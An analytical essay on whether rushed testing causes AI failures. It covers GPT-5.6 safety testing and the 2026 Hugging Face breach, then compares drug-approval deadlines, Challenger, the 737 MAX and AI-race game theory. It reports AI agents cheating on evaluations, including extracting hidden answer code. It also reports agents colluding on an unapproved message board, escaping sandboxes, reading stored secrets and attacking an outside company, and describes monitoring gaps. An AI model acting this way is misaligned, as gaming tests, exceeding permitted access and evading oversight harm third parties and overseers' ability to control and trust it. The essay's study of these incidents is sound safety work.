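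Automation lets developers fit more testing into a day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip searching for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. The search would take one chip about 80 years, but 10,000 chips could finish it in three days.

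The same document describes a way to estimate before release how a model will behave afterwards. OpenAI took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write the last reply in each, and counted how many of the new replies broke OpenAI's rules. When the company tried the method on GPT-5.5, the typical estimate differed from the rate in real use by a factor of about 1.2. This is an improvement, because developers used to learn these rates only after launch. The method is less helpful for catastrophic risks, since hardly any ordinary conversations involve an attempt to build a weapon.

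OpenAI says it tested harder than ever, but this is the company's own account, and it concerns safeguards, which are only part of what needs checking. Outside testers still found serious gaps. According to the Center for AI Safety, the UK's AI Security Institute discovered universal jailbreaks for hacking requests "within hours", although OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release. Even a few hours of skilled testing can evidently find serious problems, so short tests are still useful, but cutting those hours could have left these jailbreaks undiscovered before release.

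### When the US government asked for a delay

In 2026 some pressure to release models more cautiously came from the US government. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the Trump administration wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials approving each customer's access. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, calls it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

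The limited preview began on 26 June, as R&D World reported, and the public release followed on 9 July, so the request delayed the public release by 13 days. OpenAI wrote in the preview version of the system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-5.6*, that it was continuing to test safeguards during that time. METR published its evaluation on the day the preview began, so its findings didn't depend on the delay.

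The government had already intervened more strongly with Anthropic, directing it to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic later released them again.

These episodes show that a leading developer can hold back a finished model for two weeks when the government asks. They are weaker evidence that testing has become more thorough. The administration has kept its framework for evaluating frontier models private (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*), so outsiders can't tell which tests officials want or how long they think those tests should take.

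### Why days are a poor measure

METR could not reliably estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated on the tests, not because METR lacked time. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one case, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

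If METR counted the model's cheating attempts as failures, its estimate was about 11 hours. If it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. Another month of running the same tasks would have produced more cheating and the same dispute over how to score it. METR needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on. Despite the uncertain estimate, it judged, partly from OpenAI's other results, that the model was not far beyond the existing frontier.

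Testing time per model also doesn't show how often companies release models. Suppose a developer used to launch one model a year after 26 weeks of testing and now launches ten a year after three weeks each. Testing time per model would have fallen by almost 90%, but total testing time would have risen from 26 weeks a year to 30. Whether that is safer depends on how different the models are. Ten small updates may need little new work, since much of the testing of one carries over to the next. If one of the ten is a large jump, three weeks may be far too short, and the annual total wouldn't show this.

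Settling the question would require knowing, for each model, when testers got each version, how much computing and staff time they used, what access they had, and whether anything they found changed the release. Developers hold nearly all of this information, but new laws may bring some of it out. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the first state law requiring yearly independent audits of AI developers. Auditors with access to internal records could check the testing dates against the claims in the system cards.

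## Did haste cause the AI failures known so far?

One way to find out whether hurried testing does harm is to ask whether more time would have prevented past AI failures. Two failures have a detailed public record. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and in July 2026 its models broke into Hugging Face during a test. In both cases staff noticed something wrong beforehand, so it matters what they noticed, who overruled or missed it, and whether they did so because of a deadline.

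### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised poor ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and fed users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began to restore the old version three days later.

In a review published on 2 May, OpenAI traced the problem to training. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes reward an answer just for being agreeable. OpenAI concluded that this signal, along with other changes, had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

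OpenAI did test the update. It ran its usual automated evaluations, asked experienced testers to try the model, and gave the new version to a small share of users. The automated scores were good and the users liked it, but some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were already working on related problems. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' concerns and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

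OpenAI did not blame a deadline for the flattery. Running the same tests for longer might well have given the same result, because flattery tends to do well in a trial that counts how many users like an answer. Spending a few days finding out what had bothered the testers would probably have been more useful, but the company would first have had to take their unease seriously. OpenAI has since promised to let problems of this kind block a launch even when the numbers look good, which gives testers' doubts more weight but doesn't necessarily make the tests longer.

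### Six weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face was far more serious, and OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before it. In the spring of 2026 the company was training several research models that it did not plan to release. They were trained as agents, which use software tools to work through tasks on their own. Some of the tasks were impossible, for instance because they required a file the agent could not reach. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission.

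The same technical report gives the dates on which staff noticed something and describes how they responded.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
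| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the evaluation, and on 20 July it linked the activity to Hugging Face |

The agents set up a new message board on 8 July, a day after the evaluations restarted, and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of its systems to having administrator-level control across several parts. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, their own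 developer, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI took another three days to find evidence that its models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. About 95% of those involved ran on one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

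### What OpenAI and the outside investigators found

The agents were taking an evaluation called ExploitGym. In each task, a model must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a short string of data as proof. Some of the flaws cannot be exploited, so those tasks have no honest solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

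Training had made the agents more likely to cheat when they got stuck. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, and the grader rewarded it. OpenAI found that this sort of tampering and unauthorized data sharing between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company had also trained the model to persist at hard tasks and to work with other agents. It discovered both increases only after the breach, when it reviewed the agents' written reasoning.

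The two investigations differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI mainly emphasizes their attempts to look up solutions online. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could produce the expected answers by cheating. However, the agents assumed in their reasoning that the grader would also check how they had obtained an answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their improper answers days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

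OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag dangerous plans. It used them on many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors it used in its investigation after it knew what to look for.

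OpenAI had also tested the models without the protections in customers' versions, partly to measure the limits of what the models could do. When it later repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments.

OpenAI may also have missed a step in its own safety framework, which requires strong safeguards even during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking. Tyler Johnson, who founded The Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached it, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this. The company faced a version of the circular problem that Häggström raised, since it needed the result of ExploitGym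 to know how securely to run it. But a cautious developer could have assumed the worst and started with a few closely watched agents.

The outside review can't establish why OpenAI let the evaluations continue. Its terms covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sightings in May. They also excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that the company whose models escaped got to decide who investigated and what they saw. The three investigators had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" on the last of their three visits, when they had much fuller data, so ending on schedule would have left them with a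 noticeably different understanding.

### The emails about the release schedule

A New York Times investigation reported direct evidence of time pressure. Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' version of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said no extra security measures followed, in a passage that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

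This is much better evidence than an outsider's guess. The Times' reporters saw the messages, and the employees wrote them before anything had gone badly wrong, so hindsight did not shape them. The employees also complained about the gap that OpenAI later acknowledged, which was that its monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the breach.

Still, the emails do not prove that a deadline caused this failure. The employees are anonymous and the full messages aren't public. The model that did most of the damage had no release date, because OpenAI never meant to release it, but GPT-5.6 Sol did have one. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, two days before the public launch of GPT-5.6. Neither of the company's accounts connects the two events, and they may be unrelated.

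A Chinese summary of the investigation, 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, includes the views of two outside critics. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, thought OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating rivals than strengthening its own systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, blamed poor security and careless training, and added that other AI companies were not much better. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, and acknowledged that it needs to improve faster.

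In its own reports, OpenAI describes the technical causes at length but says very little about schedules. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that the technical report showed "a distinct lack of self-reflection", especially about decisions and safety culture. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs. The lack of detail about schedules is therefore weak evidence that deadlines played no part.

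### Would more time have prevented the breach?

Running the same test for longer would probably have made things worse. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board the more they reasoned. It had allowed some of them far more reasoning than customers get, to measure their full ability. To help, any extra time would have had to go into securing the test environment before the agents started.

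Haste looks most plausible as a cause in the two days after 5 July. Responders had just discovered that agents controlled one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet. OpenAI had preserved the compromised service's storage. If it had examined what the agents had written there before resuming the evaluations, it would have had a good chance of discovering how they were working together.

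But some of OpenAI's staff already knew about the message board, so the company didn't need more time to discover it. One team had seen it in use in late May, and responders came across it again on 27 June. Staff who knew could have told the leaders who handled the July incident in a short conversation. In its blog post, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", although its technical report from the same day uses "could" instead of "should". OpenAI's remedies include clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run.

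Poor communication and haste are hard to separate. Staff preparing a launch may be less willing to interrupt one another, and an on-call engineer who knows executives want quick results may be more reluctant to stop a run. There is no public evidence of what the staff on call on 27 June were thinking. They may simply have misjudged an unfamiliar problem, since nobody had dealt with hundreds of cooperating agents before.

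The agents could get out because the infrastructure was weak. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, and the agents got past it by combining flaws that nobody had known about. More testing of the same kind might have missed them too. Auditors reviewing the design could have asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated shared a service, without knowing about any particular flaw. But redesigning the system would have taken engineers' time, and OpenAI did much of this work only after the breach, when it delayed major training runs.

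The fault in training is more fundamental, because it explains why the agents attacked anything at all. A slower company that rewarded the same cheating would have trained much the same model. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and the scale of its training runs make it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution. A smaller or slower run would give staff more chance to find the broken tasks, but only if they looked for them. The written reasoning that revealed the rise in cheating was available to OpenAI before July.

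Haste was probably one of several causes, but not the main one. The training fault and the missing monitors contributed more, because the fault made the agents likely to attack and the lack of monitors left OpenAI unaware of the attack. The emails suggest that executives put the release schedule ahead of better monitoring. If the employees described the exchange correctly, the deadline contributed to the breach by keeping a known safeguard out of the tests, even though OpenAI did not shorten the tests.

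### Similar incidents at Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic has reported incidents in its own evaluations in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to a METR proposal covered in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). According to 杨, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases in which their most powerful systems left a test environment and attacked other computers without the company's knowledge. The case mentioned earlier, in which Claude used a sandbox flaw to read files during outside testing, was milder.

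In these cases, as at OpenAI, the containment around a test failed, so more preparation might have helped, though a longer evaluation would not have. It is harder to judge whether these companies were in a hurry, because that would require internal correspondence like the emails the Times obtained from OpenAI.

Similar failures occurred at several companies, which makes it less likely that one company's haste explains them all. These companies all use reinforcement learning, which can reward cheating, and all now test models that are good at finding flaws in software. But they also compete with one another, so a shared rush could have produced the same pattern.

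### Why the known cases are a poor sample

To measure how much haste raises the risk, researchers need to know how often developers hurry when nothing goes wrong, but people rarely investigate tests that went well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 tests end in serious failure and that 16 of those 20 followed hurried preparation. If developers hurried 80 of the 100 tests, then 16 of the 80 hurried tests failed and 4 of the 20 careful ones, which is 20% in both groups, so haste made no difference. If they hurried only 40, the failure rate was 40% for hurried tests and about 7% for careful ones, a sixfold difference. Even a perfect account of each failure would not show which case is closer to the truth.

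Which failures are known also depends on who looked for them. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' actions during training and evaluation much more widely. By 25 September it had notified "dozens of third parties" about cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls or harmed an online service, according to a passage quoted in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*. OpenAI described most of the cases it had found as less severe. METR had separately documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. A developer that never searches its records will appear to have a better history than one that does, so comparisons between fast and slow companies are unreliable.

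A few cases can still prove that something is possible. The GPT-4o update shows that a company can get a correct warning from its testers and launch anyway because the data look favourable. The Hugging Face breach shows that agents can do serious damage during a test, and that a company can restart a dangerous test before it understands what went wrong.

None of these failures was a catastrophe. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days. Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences of the breach were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI's response did little to limit the damage, because the company did not know that its models were responsible until a week after the attack had ended. By then many of the agents had finished their runs and Hugging Face had cut off their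 access.

How close the breach came to something worse depends partly on what the agents would have been willing to do. Some recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Others had doubts but carried on when another agent gave them permission. METR and Redwood Research did not investigate whether the agents would have caused more severe harm in other circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

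## What do medicine, aviation and spaceflight show about deadlines and safety?

Drug regulators have approved hundreds of products, each with a known approval date and later safety record, so researchers can compare hurried decisions with unhurried ones. Nobody can yet do this for AI tests. Spaceflight and aviation disasters provide fewer cases, but official investigators have read the internal documents and questioned the people who made the decisions.

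### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, faced no real time limit on its reviews. Congress then let the FDA charge drug companies fees and, in return, required it to meet deadlines. The FDA had six months to decide on priority drugs, which offer a major improvement or treat conditions with no good alternative. It had twelve months, later cut to ten, to decide on other drugs. If it missed the deadline on more than a tenth of its reviews, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

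In a study published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before one of these deadlines with drugs approved at any other time, and checked which ones later had serious safety problems. The FDA pointed out errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that summer. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reports that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 5% of the 226 other drugs. The odds of either outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were about 3.4 times as high for the near-deadline drugs. The uncorrected percentages gave a ratio of more than 5.

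In a later, larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues first confirmed that the deadlines had changed the FDA's behaviour. For priority drugs still under review, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such peak.

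They then compared the later safety records of up to 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
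| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Some dosage forms discontinued | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges are wide because few drugs had serious safety problems. In the corrected 2008 figures, about 13 of the 88 near-deadline drugs did, compared with about four expected at the rate for other drugs. The finding therefore rests on roughly nine extra drugs over thirteen years, and a few misclassified warnings could change it considerably.

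A drug approved near the deadline hadn't necessarily had a short review. Under the ten-month limit, the FDA approved very few ordinary drugs before the tenth month, so most of those in the comparison group had probably missed the deadline and had a longer review. One might expect those drugs to be more troublesome, which makes their better record more striking. Their record also suggests that the damage comes from hurrying the last stage of review.

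In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish drug labels at the end of a review, with too little time to consult outside advisers. A label sets the dose and names the patients who should not take the drug, so a careless one can make a useful drug dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues propose rushed labeling as a likely mechanism but did not test it directly.

The FDA rejected the conclusion. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, told reporters that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and could always refuse, according to CTV News. A more serious challenge came from *Time Enough for Safety*, in which Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist,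 had also replied to the original study, so he had a stake in the dispute, as Carpenter did. With so few failures, though, the lack of a statistically significant link isn't good evidence that deadlines are harmless.

Later work avoids part of the problem by studying deadlines unrelated to any individual drug. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea approved 18.6% of their drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months, although no formal target falls at the end of the calendar year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries. Regulators seem to have been trying to finish pending reviews before holidays and the end of each month and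 year.

Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including deaths, and the excess was larger in especially busy Decembers. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that December drugs were more novel or that companies had timed their applications to get an easy review. Side-effect reports are a crude measure because popular drugs attract more of them. Still, the December pattern suggests that rushed reviews probably let through more harm, though the threefold figure from the earlier work is too fragile to rely on.

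### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, allowing hot gas to escape.

The safety check had been weakened years before the Challenger accident. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, early tests had implied that the booster joint had a serious flaw, but Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, did not accept this. NASA did not accept its own engineers' view that the design was unacceptable. As the problems multiplied, NASA played them down in briefings and eventually treated the flaw as an acceptable risk.

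Meanwhile NASA was trying to fly more often. One early plan called for a mission every week, and in 1985 the agency was still projecting 24 flights a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had not provided the resources for that schedule and that nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system. The safety programme, which had been extensive in the Apollo years, had become ineffective.

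The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could stiffen the O-rings, and the company advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C). The forecast was much colder. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recounts how Thiokol executives and Marshall's project managers rejected the calls for a delay. Thiokol's management reversed its advice while its engineers still objected. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

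The flight schedule helps explain why NASA kept flying instead of stopping to redesign the joint. It doesn't explain the original flaw, because NASA began to speed up launches only in 1982, after the joint had been designed and tested. A slower programme that kept its engineers' objections from senior officials could also have lost a shuttle. At OpenAI in 2026, as at NASA, some staff had seen the danger but the people in charge had not heard about it.

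### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people (House Transportation Committee, 2020). In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when it should not have.

MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one bad reading could set it off. Design audits are meant to catch this kind of weakness, and aviation engineers have long known to ask what happens when a sensor fails. But the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved the design without knowing that it depended on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly, according to Roll Call's *House committee* (2020). Oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was also weak. Some Boeing employees who did safety work on the FAA's behalf failed to alert it to possible problems. FAA managers also overruled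 their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the investigators' findings quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus aircraft. Managers put up countdown clocks to remind staff of the schedule and made extensive efforts to cut costs and keep the production line moving. The committee's report, quoted by ASIS International, identified several instances in which these goals "jeopardized the safety of the flying public".

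That pressure affected MCAS largely through decisions about pilot training. The MAX was the twelfth version of the 737, and Boeing wanted pilots of the previous version to be able to fly it without expensive simulator training. Boeing therefore had a reason to present MCAS as a minor addition, and it left the program out of the pilots' manuals. Describing MCAS as a powerful new control system would have invited closer scrutiny and possibly a training requirement, both of which could have delayed the plane and reduced sales.

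This is a stronger link between competition and a weakened check than anything in the Challenger record, but the committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it isn't a bipartisan finding. Boeing was also trying to save money as well as time, so a later launch date alone might not have changed its decision about training. Like the known AI failures, these two cases are a poor sample, because each inquiry began with a disaster.

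### How the Covid-19 vaccines were made quickly

A new vaccine usually takes many years to develop, partly because companies spend much of that time waiting. They finish one trial, study the results and raise money before starting the next, and they build a factory only when success looks likely. Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trial in late July 2020, and the FDA authorised their vaccine for emergency use on 11 December.

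Covid-19 vaccine developers saved time mainly by overlapping steps. Pfizer and BioNTech combined early and late trials under one plan, which avoided a long gap between stages. Companies made millions of doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and governments carried much of the financial risk. Regulators in Britain and the European Union began reading data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. Years of earlier research on related coronaviruses and on mRNA, the genetic material in two of the vaccines, also gave developers a head start.

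The central safety check stayed in place. Half of the roughly 44,000 people in the Pfizer trial received a placebo, and independent experts monitored the results. The FDA also required at least half of the participants to have been followed for two months after their last dose. The White House at first resisted this rule, which made authorisation before the November election very unlikely, but the FDA published it anyway. An outside advisory committee then discussed the evidence in public.

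The epidemic made the trial much faster. Researchers needed a certain number of infections to compare the two groups, and because the virus was spreading fast, they soon had 170, only eight of them among vaccinated people.

The programmes did give up long follow-up before authorisation, and some side effects were discovered only afterwards. In April 2021 US officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among about 6.8 million doses. At that rate, a trial with 22,000 vaccinated people would have had about a 2% chance of including a case, however long it lasted. For a 95% chance, researchers would have had to vaccinate more than three million people. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?*, write that trials before approval cannot reveal many rare but serious reactions, and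 recommend closer monitoring once a drug is on sale.

### The price of waiting

When the FDA authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine, the disease was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day. Few delays in medicine are that deadly, but slow approval of any effective drug can harm people who would have benefited from it. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours free markets, adds that slow and expensive approval does less visible harm too, because companies develop fewer drugs.

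Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they don't conclude that regulators should always take longer. They could not measure how many patients the drugs approved in those reviews had helped. If regulators are normally too cautious, a little haste might do more good than harm. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that the deadlines may have been beneficial overall.

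Whether rushing a drug's approval saves lives overall depends partly on how many lives the drug would save. Suppose a drug would save 12,000 lives a year, so a two-month delay would mean 2,000 more deaths. If the corrected 2008 figures are right and haste fully explains them, rushing raises the chance of a serious safety problem from 5% to 15%. Rushing would then cause more deaths than it prevents only if such a problem killed more than 20,000 people on average. For a drug that would save 120 lives a year, the threshold is 200, so a regulator could reasonably rush the first drug but not the second.

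### What carries over to AI

The evidence about how people behave under a deadline probably applies best to AI. FDA reviewers don't profit when a drug goes on sale, and the agency can refuse any application, yet its decisions seem to have suffered when time ran short. AI developers test their own products and lose revenue when they delay a release. Outside testers mostly get only the access the developer allows, so AI testing is closer to Boeing's arrangement than to the FDA's. There is therefore little reason to expect deadlines to do less harm in AI, although nobody can use a threefold rise in drug problems to estimate the size of the effect for AI models.

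Extra time may help less in AI, however, because testers often don't know what to look for. A drug reviewer knows to check the liver and the heart. Thiokol's engineers could say which part might fail and at what temperature, and a few more days would have brought warmer weather. OpenAI, by contrast, had no standard test for hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board.

AI differs most from these fields in whether people can correct a mistake afterwards. Medicine can tolerate imperfect testing because regulators monitor drugs after approval and can still act. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of treatments for rare diseases approved in the United States between 1999 and 2018, found that 31 of some 214 drugs had a serious safety event after approval, on average four years later. Regulators dealt with nearly all of these by changing the label, and suspended only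 one drug, for two months. Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX until Boeing had fixed it, though only after a second crash. An AI developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thieves have copied or the public has downloaded. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, they couldn't correct the mistake at all. In the drug example, that would mean a loss with no upper limit, and even a small rise in its probability could outweigh a large benefit from speed.

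The vaccine programmes are a useful example for some AI work. Developers can build new evaluations, secure their test environments and bring in auditors while a model is still in training. But vaccine makers could stockpile doses before the trial results came in because an unused dose harms nobody. Training a more powerful model before understanding the current one carries a different kind of risk, since a model can do damage even during training.

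## Why do competing developers skip safety steps?

Boeing rushed the 737 MAX because Airbus had a new aircraft to sell, and executives at OpenAI reportedly put a release schedule ahead of better monitoring. Two cases are too few to show how often competition has this effect. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can identify the conditions in which sensible competitors would cut their precautions even though all would be better off if nobody did. It can't show how often this happens either, because it starts from assumptions about what companies want.

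### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

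The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

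Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, the maximum capability is 1, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Even with a 10% chance of disaster if it wins, its expected payoff rises to about 0.54, while its rival's falls to about 0.41. The rival therefore has a reason to cut safety too. Once both are at 0.9, each has an expected payoff of only 0.45, below the original 0.5, but each could still gain by cutting a little more.

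They stop at 0.5. A team that went down to 0.4 would again win 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff would be about 0.24, slightly less than the 0.25 it gets by staying at 0.5. Economists call such a point a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team expects half of what it would if both had stayed safe. Both teams consider a disaster the worst possible outcome, but they consider losing equally bad.

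For any number of teams that don't know their capabilities, the formula is

chance of disaster = 1 − *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

where *μ* is the maximum capability, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. If *μ* is at least as large as *e* × *n*, the teams choose complete safety and the chance is zero.

### More rivals, more hostility, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everybody's. The table applies their formulas to four races.

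| Race | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, otherwise the same | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by making its own unlikely victory riskier. But extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then skip safety steps, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

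In the model, the risk always falls when teams are less hostile to each other or when the maximum capability is higher. With a higher maximum, differences in skill decide more races, so a team gains less by skimping on safety.

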